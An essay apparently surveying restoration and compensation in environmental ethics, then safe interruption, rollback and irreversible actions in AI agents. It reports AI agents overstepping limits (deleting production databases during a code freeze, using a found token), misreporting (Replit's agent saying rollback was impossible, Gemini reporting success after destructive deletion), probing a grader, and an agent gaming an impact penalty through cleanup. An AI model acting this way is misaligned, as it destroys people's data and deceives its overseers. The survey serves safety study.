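Elliot grants, for the sake of argument, that engineers could recreate the dunes so well that close inspection would reveal no difference. He notes that the restoration would still be incomplete, because nobody will put the minerals back. The company's defenders then argue that two identical landscapes must have the same value. Elliot replies that this assumes what they need to prove, that only a thing's present features can affect its value.

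His examples come mostly from art. The council wants to lay a sewer through his garden, where there is a sculpture too fragile to move. It offers to replace the sculpture with a copy that no expert could tell from the original. He might prefer the copy to nothing, but he wouldn't accept it as full compensation. In another case, he admires a carved bone object until he learns that somebody killed a person to get the bone. The object has not changed, but he no longer values it as he did. Because the object's origin lowers its value here, the argument does not depend on a general preference for old or original things.

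The loss also doesn't depend on anyone noticing it. If a thief secretly swaps Elliot's Vermeer for a perfect replica, Elliot has lost something of value without knowing it. Elliot then imagines John, who loves wilderness, in three situations. In the first, a machine gives John the experience of hiking while he sits attached to electrodes. In the second, kidnappers leave him in a forest of plastic trees. In the third, he walks through a real forest that people have replanted on an old strip mine, with all the native species back, and believes it is untouched. Elliot thinks John gets less than he wants in every case, but ranks the replanted forest far above the plastic one.

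The replanted forest lacks unbroken causal continuity with the past. A forest that grows back by itself also lacks some of this continuity, though Elliot thinks this counts less against it. He also considers the objection that national parks are artificial because only deliberate policy keeps them wild. He answers that a fence around a forest leaves its continuity intact, which is why preventing damage differs from repairing it.

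Elliot treats naturalness as one value among many, which others may outweigh. He accepts that some natural things, such as disease, are bad, and he thinks that turning a barren landscape into a richer one may be an improvement. As a tactic, he advises environmentalists to argue first that restoration doesn't work in practice, because that argument persuades people whatever their values.

In his 1986 review of *Faking Nature*, Peter Losin objects to comparing restoration with forgery, because restoration is not a kind of deception. He suggests that cleaning the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel is a closer analogy, and nobody thinks the ceiling lost its value by being cleaned. This is a fair objection to the word "faking", but it doesn't answer the sculpture example, in which the council tells Elliot openly that he will get a copy and he still has a reason to refuse.

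Losin's other objections are more fundamental. Some people value untouched land more, but this does not prove that it is more valuable, just as desiring a thing does not make it desirable. And if "natural" means unmodified by human activity, the definition excludes human beings from nature, even though living always involves changing the world. Losin adds that even if restored land is worth less, restoration saves values that would otherwise disappear. Elliot could accept this last point without giving up his argument, since he had already said that restored land is worth having.

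Light (2009), in *Contrefaire l’art ou contrefaire la nature*, distinguishes two practices that Elliot's argument tends to treat as one. Malicious restoration serves as an excuse for doing damage, as in the mining company's offer. Benevolent restoration repairs harm that has already happened, without serving as an excuse for any. Light agrees with Elliot about malicious restoration, but compares benevolent restoration to an art restorer's work on a damaged original.

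Light also asks what Elliot could say about restoring a restoration. Elliot once admired a stand of mountain ash, but valued it less after learning that people had planted it to replace a burnt forest. Light asks what would be wrong with felling the stand and planting another if its origin makes it inferior. If an old replanted wood has become the corridor by which endangered animals travel between two protected areas, replacing it with a new wood seems clearly worse than leaving it alone. A simple division between original and restored nature does not explain why. Elliot's later work helps by allowing that a restored site gains value over time, though Light finds it unclear whether that time is counted from the damage or from the repair.

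This seems the most useful reply, because it keeps what is persuasive in Elliot's examples. If history gives a thing value, a restored thing acquires a history too. Eric Katz took a much stronger position in 1992, arguing that a restored landscape is only an artefact and that making one is a form of domination over nature. He later answered his critics in *Further Adventures in the Case against Restoration*.

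### Goodin on what compensation can make good

When nobody can restore what someone has lost, the remaining remedy is compensation, which provides something equivalent. Goodin (2010), in *Theories of compensation*, distinguishes this from restitution, which returns the object itself, and argues that something can be equivalent in two very different ways.

Means-replacing compensation gives people other means to the same ends. An artificial leg helps someone who has lost a leg to keep walking, and having someone read aloud helps a person who has lost their sight to keep up with books. Ends-displacing compensation gives people equal satisfaction from different ends, such as a Mediterranean cruise after a bereavement, so they may be as well off as before, but in a different way.

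Many economists would see no reason to care about the difference. If a person is indifferent between two bundles of goods, swapping one for the other does no harm, and the cheaper remedy is better. Goodin replies that people can be indifferent for two reasons. Someone may not mind which of two roads they take because both lead to Glasgow equally fast, and they keep the same destination either way. Or they may not mind whether they go to Glasgow or Edinburgh because both cities would be equally amusing, in which case a swap changes their destination.

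This problem rarely arises for ordinary goods. A Ford Fiesta can be replaced by another, and so can a dollar bill, unless it was a present from a grandmother. But Goodin, citing Elliot, counts works of art, keepsakes, historical landmarks and natural wonders as irreplaceable insofar as people value them for their history. Bodily and moral integrity are also largely irreplaceable. For all of these, only ends-displacing compensation is possible.

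Goodin claims that such compensation cannot justify inflicting the loss, because it forces people to give up some of their projects and take up others. This interferes with the coherence of their lives and their freedom to choose their own goals. If somebody sells your house without asking you, you have a complaint even if they get an excellent price that you would have accepted, because you never agreed to the sale. An artist who willingly sells a unique painting has no such complaint, since the artist did agree.

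People's choices seem to follow this distinction. Goodin discusses a woman who would pay $5,000 for treatment that lowers her risk of breast cancer from 10 to 5 per cent. Five percentage points are worth $5,000 to her, so by the usual calculation a healthy breast is worth $100,000. Yet if an insurer offered $20 of cover for each dollar of premium, she might reasonably refuse to spend another $5,000 on $100,000 of cover. The money would not restore the breast, so she may want only enough cover to pay her medical bills.

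Goodin concludes that it is better to prevent the loss of something irreplaceable than to compensate people for it. If prevention fails, people should still receive whatever compensation is possible, but planning to pay it does not give anyone permission to cause the loss. Paying £100,000 to the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, for example, does not justify using that figure to decide whether to buy flak jackets.

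Some policies that cause such losses may still be justified. When the Roskill Commission studied sites for a third London airport, it asked residents what sum would make up for having to move, and 8 per cent said no price would be enough. Goodin allows that building the airport might be right on balance, but the planners could not claim that payment had left these residents with no grounds for complaint.

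Goodin thinks that ends-displacing compensation, which offers people different ends in place of what they lost, is inadequate but surely better than nothing. *The Irreplaceability of Place* disputes this for people from small island states who lose their homeland. It defines irreplaceability by historical, personal and sacred value, and argues that both of Goodin's forms of compensation are inadequate, impossible or inappropriate for a homeland. In some cases, it argues, ends-displacing compensation may add to the harm.

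## Plans designed to be aborted and cleaned up

In ofer's objection, the agent uses cleanup as a trick to lower its penalty. But designers may also ask for cleanup so that people can stop a plan halfway without leaving a mess. Yudkowsky calls a plan abortable if people can readily switch from it to another plan with a very low net impact on the world.

Yudkowsky's example is an AI that has to paint a car pink and builds self-replicating nanomachines to do it. If the AI has a working shutdown button and somebody presses it halfway through, the AI suspends itself to disk, but the nanomachines may keep copying themselves. An AI with an abort button would have built the nanomachines so that one instruction, at any time, makes them and all their copies quietly destroy themselves. The AI has to do very little to abort, because it planned the cleanup when it designed the machines.

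Suppose a plan consists of the actions $a_1, \ldots, a_n$, and $b_k$ is the cleanup that would follow an abort after step $k$. With $T(s,\pi)$ again for the state that results from a sequence of actions $\pi$, the plan is abortable if, for every $k$ before the last step,

$$d\big(T(s,\; a_1 \ldots a_k\, b_k);\; s'\big) \le \varepsilon$$

where $d$ is the deviation from the baseline state $s'$ and $\varepsilon$ is the largest deviation that still counts as very low. The condition doesn't cover the finished plan, so the car stays pink.

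An abort instruction differs from the cleanup device in several ways:

| | Cleanup device | Abort instruction |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | The agent stops acting | A person gives the instruction |
| What it is for | Lowering the agent's penalty | Letting people stop a plan safely |
| When it runs | Never, if the agent keeps working | Whenever somebody aborts the plan |
| If somebody only switches the agent off | The agent's work comes down | The agent's work stays as it is |

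People can test an abort instruction by giving it halfway through a small job. They can also choose between pausing the agent and undoing its work, whereas the cleanup device undoes the work whenever a pause is long.

The abort signal has to reach every machine. If there are a trillion nanomachines and one in a billion misses the signal, a thousand survive. If the survivors double every hour, there are a trillion again after about 30 hours. A safer design would make each machine destroy itself unless it kept receiving a signal to continue. Losing the signal would then stop the painting instead of letting the machines spread. This is closer to the trigger in ofer's device, which also responds when something stops.

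### Safe to switch off

Turner's 2018 list of properties for an impact measure includes being "shutdown-safe", which means penalising plans that would be dangerous to interrupt, like juggling bombs. Turner added that such plans are more likely to go wrong if even one step fails. He later stopped endorsing the list as a way of grading impact measures, but the requirement is still useful to compare with Yudkowsky's.

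Shutdown safety is the stricter requirement, because the cleanup $b_k$ must consist of doing nothing. A surgeon who decides not to continue an operation can often close the incision and leave the patient much as before, so the operation is abortable for part of its duration. It isn't shutdown-safe, because a surgeon who just stops leaves the incision open. The nanomachines could meet both requirements if they destroyed themselves without further help from the AI.

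One of Turner's grid worlds tested something similar. An agent had to cross a dog's path to reach its goal, and the penalty counted what would happen if the agent stopped in the way. The agent waited until near the end of its plan, when stopping in the path no longer added a penalty. It did avoid a plan in which a pause would do harm, but it relied on the prediction ending soon afterwards, when a real dog would still be approaching.

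### Safe agents and tidy agents

Weld and Etzioni (1994) proposed an early design for cleanup in *The First Law of Robotics*, named after Isaac Asimov's fictional rule that a robot may not injure a human being. In one of their scenarios, a construction robot fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller, lumps of tar and an oil slick in the middle of a busy highway. In another, a software agent that has to bring disk use below 90 per cent deletes irreplaceable files without backing them up.

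Weld and Etzioni give the agent two kinds of constraint. A "dont-disturb" constraint covers conditions that the agent must never make false, such as "this file exists or there is a copy on tape". A "restore" constraint covers conditions that the agent may break along the way but should re-establish by the end, such as "this file is compressed". Let $W_0$ be the starting state, $W_j$ the state after the $j$-th of $n$ actions, and $G$ the goal. Then for each condition $c$ that is true in $W_0$,

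$$\text{dont-disturb:}\quad c \text{ is true in } W_j \text{ for every } j \text{ from } 1 \text{ to } n$$

$$\text{restore:}\quad c \text{ is true in } W_n, \text{ or } G \text{ requires } c \text{ to be false}$$

The agent does not have to restore conditions that were already false, so it does not have to clean up after anyone else. Dont-disturb constraints override the user's goal, and the goal overrides restore constraints. For example, the agent will refuse to free disk space if the only way is to delete files that have no backup, but it will leave a file uncompressed if the task can't be done otherwise.

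The planner checks each action against the dont-disturb constraints before adding it to the plan. If deleting a file would violate one, the planner can first copy the file to tape or look for another way to free the space. It handles restore constraints in a second phase, once it has a safe plan for the goal. It goes through the plan's actions, adds a cleanup goal for each condition they break, and extends the plan to meet as many of these goals as it can. It also checks the cleanup actions, since wiping a kitchen counter may drop crumbs on a clean floor.

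The exception for the goal solves the problem impact penalties had with the rescued vase and the open door. If the goal is to have the vase off the conveyor belt, no restore constraint can make the agent put it back. Going to the store doesn't require the door to stay open, so a constraint on closed doors would make the agent close it. However, designers have to list the conditions themselves, which is work they had hoped a general impact penalty would spare them.

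The two constraints also give different protection when somebody stops the agent midway. In Weld and Etzioni's model, where only the agent changes the world, a dont-disturb condition holds after every action and therefore wherever the plan stops. A restore condition has to hold only at the end, so if somebody switches off the road robot during the repair, the steamroller stays on the highway. Making "the highway is clear" a dont-disturb condition would prevent this, but it would also forbid the repair. An abortable repair would need a cleanup plan ready at every stage, which neither constraint provides.

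Planning the task first and the cleanup second can also fail, because the planner may choose an action whose mess nobody can clear up when another action would have made no mess. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they investigated, because people have arranged computers and kitchens so that most actions are easy to reverse, with reversible commands and dishwashers. The method also assumes that the agent knows the whole starting state and can predict every effect exactly, assumptions that don't fit well when, for example, a nanomachine copies itself in a car park.

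### Learning the way back

An agent that can't predict every effect of its actions may be able to learn through practice how to reverse them. In *reinforcement learning*, where an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, someone usually has to return everything to its starting state between attempts. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trains an agent to do this itself. The agent learns a forward policy for the task and a reset policy for getting back to the start, and alternates between them.

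The reset policy also checks every action that the forward policy proposes. The agent estimates $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$, the total reward the reset policy could expect after action $a$ in state $s$, and takes the action only if

$$Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a) > Q_{\min}$$

Otherwise it makes an early abort, skipping the action and letting the reset policy take over. As the agent gets better at resetting, more actions pass the test, so it can explore further from the start. If it fails to reset after a set number of attempts, it triggers a hard reset, in which somebody puts things back by hand.

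Estimates for unfamiliar situations may be badly wrong, so in most experiments the agent used 20 separate estimates and aborted if any of them fell below the threshold. With a single estimate, an agent failed to learn a puck-pushing task and still needed many hard resets.

In a small grid world, raising $Q_{\min}$ from 0 to 0.4 reduced hard resets by 78 per cent without increasing the steps the agent needed to solve the task. In the puck task, where the agent could knock the puck out of reach, it learned somewhat more slowly than an agent trained in the usual way but reached the same reward with half as many hard resets. In another task, where a simulated running robot could jump off a cliff, the method required about a tenth as many hard resets and led to a substantially higher reward, apparently because the robot spent less time stuck at the bottom.

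Allowing more attempts also reduced the number of hard resets. With one attempt, the puck agent used 64 per cent fewer than usual training would have. With four, it used about 86 per cent fewer, but its reward fell by up to a quarter.

These results are encouraging because, unlike ofer's device, the reset policy runs repeatedly, so the agent finds out when its predictions are wrong. But the agent can't learn to avoid a dangerous state until it has visited that state or a similar one and needed a hard reset. Eysenbach and colleagues also counted all hard resets as equally bad, although breaking a wine glass is worse than pushing a block out of reach. All the experiments were simulations, in which the program could measure exactly how far the agent was from its starting state. A real robot would have to estimate this from noisy sensors.

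A threshold that suits training may also be far too lenient elsewhere. If a successful reset earns 1 and a failed one earns 0, $Q_{\text{reset}}$ is the probability that the reset will succeed. A threshold of 0.4 then allows an action with a 59 per cent chance that the reset will fail. That risk may be reasonable near a simulated cliff, but not in a meadow with the last orchids.

The filter Grinsztajn and colleagues built in 2021 also checks actions in advance, but it doesn't require training a reset policy. One drawback of a reset policy is that it also undoes the task itself. In one experiment, the agent had to catch a ball in a cup and then drop it again so it could practise the catch. That is useful in training, but a robot that builds a warehouse should undo its work only if somebody aborts the job.

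### Cancelling a booking

Databases have long been able to abandon a job halfway by grouping its operations into a transaction, which takes effect either completely or not at all. To guarantee this, the system usually locks the records a transaction uses until the transaction finishes. This works badly when a transaction lasts hours or days, because anyone else who needs those records has to wait. Long transactions are also more likely to deadlock, meaning that they block one another permanently. *SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) cites an analysis in which the frequency of deadlocks grows with the fourth power of transaction size, so doubling the size makes them 16 times as frequent.

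Garcia-Molina and Salem therefore split a long transaction into a saga, a series of short transactions $T_1, \ldots, T_n$ that release their records as they finish. Each $T_i$ that the system might have to cancel comes with a compensating transaction $C_i$. The system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

$$T_1,\, T_2,\, \ldots,\, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1,\, \ldots,\, T_j,\, C_j,\, \ldots,\, C_1$$

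If the saga fails after step $j$, the system cancels the completed steps in reverse order. A compensating transaction undoes a step "from a semantic point of view" but need not restore the database's old state. If $T_i$ reserved a seat on a flight, $C_i$ subtracts one from the number of reservations. It can't write back the old number, because other people may have booked or cancelled in the meantime.

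This example extends one in *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990). A flight has 100 seats, 95 of them taken, and the airline has turned away ten bookings. A group of five reserves seats and pays £1,000, but the saga then fails because the group can't get a hotel.

| Event | Seats taken | Bookings turned away | Paid by the group |
|---|---|---|---|
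| Start | 95 | 10 | £0 |
| $T_1$: the group reserves five seats | 100 | 10 | £0 |
| $T_2$: the airline charges the group | 100 | 10 | £1,000 |
| A family of three tries to book | 100 | 11 | £1,000 |
| Another customer cancels two seats | 98 | 11 | £1,000 |
| $C_2$: the airline refunds the group | 98 | 11 | £0 |
| $C_1$: the airline releases five seats | 93 | 11 | £0 |

Writing back the original 95 would leave two seats marked as taken that nobody holds. Subtracting five gives the correct count, 93. But if the group had never booked, the family would have got its seats, and the flight would have ended with 96 seats taken and only ten bookings turned away. The compensation has cancelled the group's booking but not its effect on the family. Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge that the system does not notify anyone who saw the partial results. The group's bank statement has changed too. The website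 Enterprise Integration Patterns notes that reversing a bank transaction leaves both the mistaken transfer and the compensating one on record.

Korth and colleagues call a cancellation sound if the database ends up as it would have if only the other transactions had run. This definition is close to the inaction baseline because it compares the result with a history in which the cancelled step never happened. They proved that a cancellation is sound if each of its operations can swap places with each operation of the affected transactions without changing the result. Subtracting five and adding three can swap places if there is room for everyone, but on a full flight the order determines whether the family gets on. Korth and colleagues still considered an unsound result of this kind intuitively acceptable.

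*Consistency and Correctness in Data-Oriented Workflow Systems* (Stonebraker, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for backing out a failed job. The system should reach the result it would get by restoring everything to the moment the job began and then rerunning the other completed jobs. The paper points out that compensation alone doesn't guarantee this. Suppose an employee on $100 a day gets a 10 per cent raise and then another of $5, for a total of $115. Cancelling the first raise by dividing by 1.1 gives $104.55 instead of the correct $105. In the flight example, the standard would give the family its three seats, though by then they may have booked with another airline.

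Some steps have no good compensation. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and cancelling a cheque with a message to the bank, but they doubt that anyone can undo firing a missile. Stonebraker and colleagues recommend putting an irreversible step, such as paying out cash, at the end of a job. A job with several such steps should be split into several jobs, each ending with one of those steps. Every job then remains reversible until its last step. The same order would help an agent with an abortable plan, but only if the task allows it. The warehouse robot can't leave stripping the turf until last, because it has to do that before it can pour any concrete.

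The cleanup can also fail. If a compensating transaction contains a bug, the system can neither finish the saga nor cancel it, and Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest preparing an alternative version or calling a programmer. A crash could also destroy the cleanup program, so they propose that the first transaction, $T_1$, store all the later programs, including the compensating ones, before anything else happens. Likewise, an agent would have to test and store its means of cleanup before doing anything that might need cleaning up.

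A half-finished job can also be completed instead of cancelled. A system that saves its progress can resume a saga after a crash and finish it without compensating transactions. Similarly, once a surgeon has removed a diseased valve, finishing the operation is much safer than trying to put the old valve back.

### The hazard of being able to reverse everything

The ability to reverse a large effect at any time can itself do great harm. If the nanomachines held up a bridge instead of colouring a car, an abort signal could bring the bridge down. A thief with the code or a careless operator could send the signal, and a faulty receiver could register one that was never sent. If the chance of a false signal is 1 per cent each year, the chance of at least one in 30 years is about 26 per cent.

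The danger of a cleanup mechanism depends partly on how general its power is. A compensating transaction can cancel only the kind of step it belongs to, and a self-destruct mechanism can destroy only the machine it is in. ofer's cleanup device needs much more general tools, so it is more hazardous than a narrow abort instruction. Even a narrow instruction, though, can destroy something people depend on.

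It also depends on how long the power lasts. Let $p$ be the chance that a plan goes wrong in a given year, $q$ the chance that the abort then works, and $H$ the harm it would prevent. Let $f$ be the chance of a false signal and $D$ the damage that one would do. Keeping the abort instruction for another year is worthwhile if

$$p\,q\,H > f\,D$$

Suppose that during construction $p$ is 0.02, $q$ is 0.9, $H$ is 100, $f$ is 0.01 and $D$ is 20. The abort instruction prevents 1.8 units of expected harm and causes 0.2, so it is worth having. Ten years later, the bridge has proved sound and a town depends on it, so $p$ has fallen to 0.001 and $D$ has risen to 50. The instruction now prevents 0.09 units and causes 0.5, so people should disable it.

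Sagas limit the power in much this way. Once a saga is complete, the system no longer cancels its steps. If a customer returns the goods later, Stonebraker and colleagues would handle that as a separate job. In an agent's plan, the abort instruction would likewise expire once people had accepted the finished work. Demolishing the bridge would then require a new decision, and somebody could first check whether anyone was on it.

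Designers may also approve a riskier plan than they need because it includes an abort instruction. To paint the car pink, for example, they could use a spray gun, which stops when somebody lets go of the trigger. People who trust an abort button might be no more careful than the agent that learned with rollback.

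## Undo and rollback in present AI agents

Many AI agents already have an undo feature. These agents are language models connected to tools that let them edit files, run commands, change databases and send messages. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how coding assistants such as Cursor and Claude Code let an operator rewind the agent to an earlier point and try again.

An undo button works by restoring a recorded state. A snapshot is a copy of a disk or database at one moment. Version control, usually Git, keeps every version of a project's files that somebody has committed. A checkpoint records the agent's own state, typically its conversation and the files it has edited. With a full record, nobody has to work out how to reverse what the agent did, and undoing a million changes is hardly more difficult than undoing one. Snapshots can also take up little space, because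 many systems keep extra copies only of the parts that change afterwards. If an agent changes 200 megabytes on a 100-gigabyte disk, the snapshot takes up about 200 megabytes.

Undo can restore only what was recorded. Git can't bring back a file that nobody committed, and a checkpoint on a laptop doesn't include the bank's database or a customer's inbox. Google's documentation for ADK, its toolkit for building agents, warns that rewinding a session does not undo effects outside it. A restore can also undo more than the user intended. Cursor users complained that undoing one agent's work also reversed the work of other agents.

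*Revisable by Design* sorts an agent's actions into four classes by what it takes to reverse them. The examples here are new.

| What the action does | Example | What reversal takes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing | Reading a file | Nothing |
| Has an exact inverse | Editing a file whose old version is on record | Usually very little |
| Can only be compensated | Booking a seat with a cancellation fee | A cost that nobody can avoid once the agent has acted |
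| Cannot be compensated | Disclosing a trade secret | Impossible |

If 95 per cent of a task's actions belong to the first two rows, a run of 200 actions should contain at least 10 from the other two. *Revisable by Design* argues that only better tools, such as a booking service that adds free cancellation, can reduce these costs, not a better model or prompt. This is right for actions the agent has already taken, but a better planner could avoid some of them in the first place.

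### Paying twice

Restoring a checkpoint can make things worse if the agent has already acted on the outside world. Suppose an agent transfers $500, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint made before the transfer. The money is still gone, but the agent has no record of sending it, so it sends another $500.

Ordinary programs avoid duplicate payments by attaching a reference number to each request. If a program repeats a request, it reuses the number, and the bank ignores the duplicate. A language model restored to an earlier state tends to rewrite the request with a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. When Zheng and colleagues tested this with simulated services, all 10 restores produced a duplicate action, compared with none in 10 runs without a restore. None of the 12 agent frameworks they surveyed guaranteed that each tool call would take effect exactly once.

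One proposal is to keep a log of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint. When a restored agent repeats a request, a second model would compare it with the log and return the old answer instead of acting again. The proposal had not yet been implemented, and the second model could misjudge whether two requests mean the same thing.

Researchers have paid little attention to rollback. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memories between sessions, reports that only 27 of 435 works offer any rollback mechanism.

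### STRATUS

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that repairs failures in cloud services, undoes the repairs that don't work and tries again. One agent detects failures, another diagnoses them, a third carries out repairs, and a fourth undoes them. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access. The repair and undo agents can change the services, but never at the same time, so they can't interfere with each other.

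STRATUS measures how bad a state $s$ is by its severity,

$$\mu(s) = w_1|A| + w_2|V| + w_3|L|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of active alerts, $|V|$ the number of broken service guarantees, $|L|$ the number of unhealthy machines, and the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ are positive. A complete outage has infinite severity.

Before a repair, the system records the current state. The repair agent then runs at most 20 commands. If the severity has not increased, the repair stays. Otherwise, the undo agent restores the recorded state, and the repair agent can try another plan, up to nine times.

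STRATUS puts each change on a stack, together with the previous state of whatever it changed. The undo agent reverses the latest change first and restores only the parts of the cloud that the repair touched. STRATUS blocks any command that has no matching undo, or replaces it with one that does. For example, instead of deleting a file, it moves the file to a backup disk.

Chen and colleagues prove that severity between repairs never exceeds its level when the failure was detected. A repair is kept only if it doesn't raise severity, and undoing a failed repair returns severity to its earlier level. In one of their examples, severity starts at 15, climbs to 24 and then 30 during a bad upgrade, and returns to 15 after the undo. The guarantee does not cover the time during a repair, when severity in this example doubled and customers would have noticed. It also assumes that undo is exact, which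 Chen and colleagues accept is hard to ensure for an application's internal data and for interactions with outside systems.

STRATUS was tested on 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab, a benchmark that creates failures in emulated cloud services. It ran on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. The last column is the total cost divided by the number of problems solved.

| Version | Problems solved | Average time per problem | Average cost per problem | Cost per solved problem |
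|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo and retry | 9 | 812 seconds | $0.88 | $1.27 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds | $0.16 | $1.06 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 1,222 seconds | $0.93 | $4.03 |

The best competing agent with the same model solved 6. Thirteen problems is a small sample, but the gap between 9 solved with undo and 3 without it is striking because both versions could retry. Without undo, each retry started from the mess left by the last attempt, and retrying solved only one more problem than a single attempt did.

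On another benchmark, ITBench, STRATUS solved 9 of 18 problems (50 per cent), while the benchmark's own agent had a success rate of 9.2 per cent. This result is weaker evidence because in eight of the problems the artificial fault disappeared when STRATUS restarted the affected component. A restart would not fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting.

The test for keeping a repair has the same weakness as a penalty that measures too few things. If a repair clears an alert but also deletes customer records that no alert covers, severity falls and the repair stays. Requiring an undo for every command gives some protection, since the records would still be on the backup disk, but somebody has to notice that they are missing. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of reliability research, recommends safety rules that allow rollback for agents in general. This seems sensible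 as long as nobody treats rollback as a substitute for checking what changed.

### Holding effects back

Another approach is to delay irreversible actions. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and Liu, 2026) treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent's changes to local files stay reversible, and its outgoing effects wait in a queue until the system has checked the complete sequence of actions. Cordon reduced failures involving irreversible effects, with only modest increases in delays and approvals.

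This works well for an email at the end of a task. It is less useful when the agent needs a reply to continue. For example, a hotel can't confirm a booking request that is still in the queue. The agent then has to send the request early and rely on a compensating transaction if the plan fails.

Several related tools have appeared within about two years. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026) cites, among others, AgentGit, which gives groups of agents a form of version control, and SagaLLM, which adds transaction guarantees to their plans.

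Checking tasks one at a time can still let risks accumulate. Suppose a company allows any action with a risk of up to 5 units and wants the total to stay below 20. If 100 agents each send an email with a risk of 1 unit, every email passes, but the total is five times the limit. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a shared budget that the system charges before each irreversible action, refusing any action that would exceed what remains. In its tests, checks on individual actions approved everything, and the total risk exceeded the shared limit by up to 48 times. The shared budget kept every run within the limit, provided the system charged each action correctly. How to set those charges remains an open problem. Turner's budget similarly depended on a sensible unit of impact.

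### How often agents act irreversibly

The largest measurement, in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), used a random sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) from customers who use the company's models through its programming interface. Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls. About 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. Of all the calls, about 80 per cent came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way.

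A rate of 0.8 per cent is low for a single action, but the risk adds up over a long task. If each call independently had that chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55 per cent chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so many tasks will contain none and others several. Most will also be harmless, such as routine emails to customers.

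The figure could be too high or too low. Anthropic could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. Claude also saw each call without the rest of the session, and whether a deletion is reversible often depends on backups that the call doesn't mention. Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where version control is common, so the rate may rise as agents spread to other work. The data also cover only one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026.

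*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) presents AgentRelBench, a benchmark that tests agents on customer service and IT administration and judges the damage by fixed rules, not with another language model. It distinguishes damage that the agent's tools can't repair, such as a deletion or a sent notification, from acts that nobody can take back even though the data are easy to restore. For example, an agent that makes a change without the required approval of a review board can reset the database field, but it will still have acted without permission. The history-dependent utility functions in Turner's penalty set treat such acts in much the same way.

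*AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should. In one test, the instruction was to archive a single file and then delete everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash carried it out without asking, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. In another test, an agent's transfer of $5 million failed only because the account didn't contain enough money.

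Agents can destroy the things they are trying to repair. *InfraBench* (2026) examined action logs from 515 attempts at infrastructure tasks and flagged 27 risky actions. Most were attempts to probe the program that graded the agents, but three were destructive file operations. These included deleting a live copy of a database and wiping a machine to make it rejoin its group after a network fault. The review did not cover every action, so there may have been more destructive operations.

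### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. During a code freeze, when the agent was not supposed to change anything, it deleted the app's production database, which held the real data.

In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent then told him it had destroyed every version of his database and that Replit's rollback did not cover databases. He later found that the rollback did work. Fortune (2025) reported that he recovered the data manually and thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known what options it had. The correct answer was in Replit's quick-start guide, which The Stack quoted as stating that a rollback also discards database changes.

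Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and worked on a planning-only mode for the agent.

ofer's objection involved an agent that might predict too good a cleanup. Lemkin's agent made the opposite mistake. This would only make an agent with an impact penalty more cautious beforehand, but after an accident it could lead the owner to give up on data that still exist.

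### PocketOS, April 2026

In April 2026, a Cursor agent running Claude deleted the production database of PocketOS, which provides software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. It found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the deletion took nine seconds, and the agent later wrote that it had guessed instead of checking.

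The founder, Jer Crane, believed the backups were gone too, because they were on the same volume. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* quotes him as saying that PocketOS was rebuilding what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. On 27 April, he announced that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware.

Giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable on screen. Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for events such as fires and hardware failures. Abdelwahab doesn't specify which copy Railway used for the recovery.

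The deletion would have been easy to undo if someone had made it through Railway's website, which waited 48 hours before deleting anything. The API the agent used deleted the volume immediately. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, another customer asked for any restore point from before the evening of 13 April, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the API. This helps without requiring agents to be more careful, which supports the argument in *Revisable by Design* that changing the tools is what reduces the harm from a mistake.

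### A cleanup that destroyed the original

In February 2026, an agent destroyed a live system while tidying up. The engineer Alexey Grigorev, writing as alexeyondata, described the incident step by step in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*.

Grigorev ran a platform for online courses on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed it with Terraform, a program that builds and removes cloud systems and keeps a state file listing everything it has built. He wanted to add a second website and decided to have it share the existing setup, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. Claude Code advised him to keep the two separate.

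Grigorev had recently changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated the platform as if it did not exist and started building everything again. He stopped it, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude Code to identify the duplicates and delete only those.

While the agent was deleting the duplicates, Grigorev copied over the old state file and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the real platform, and he didn't notice. The agent then proposed deleting the remaining duplicates with a single Terraform command, calling this "cleaner and simpler". That seemed logical to Grigorev, so he let it continue. The command removed everything on the list, including the network, the servers and a database with two and a half years of students' work. The automatic snapshots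 disappeared with the database.

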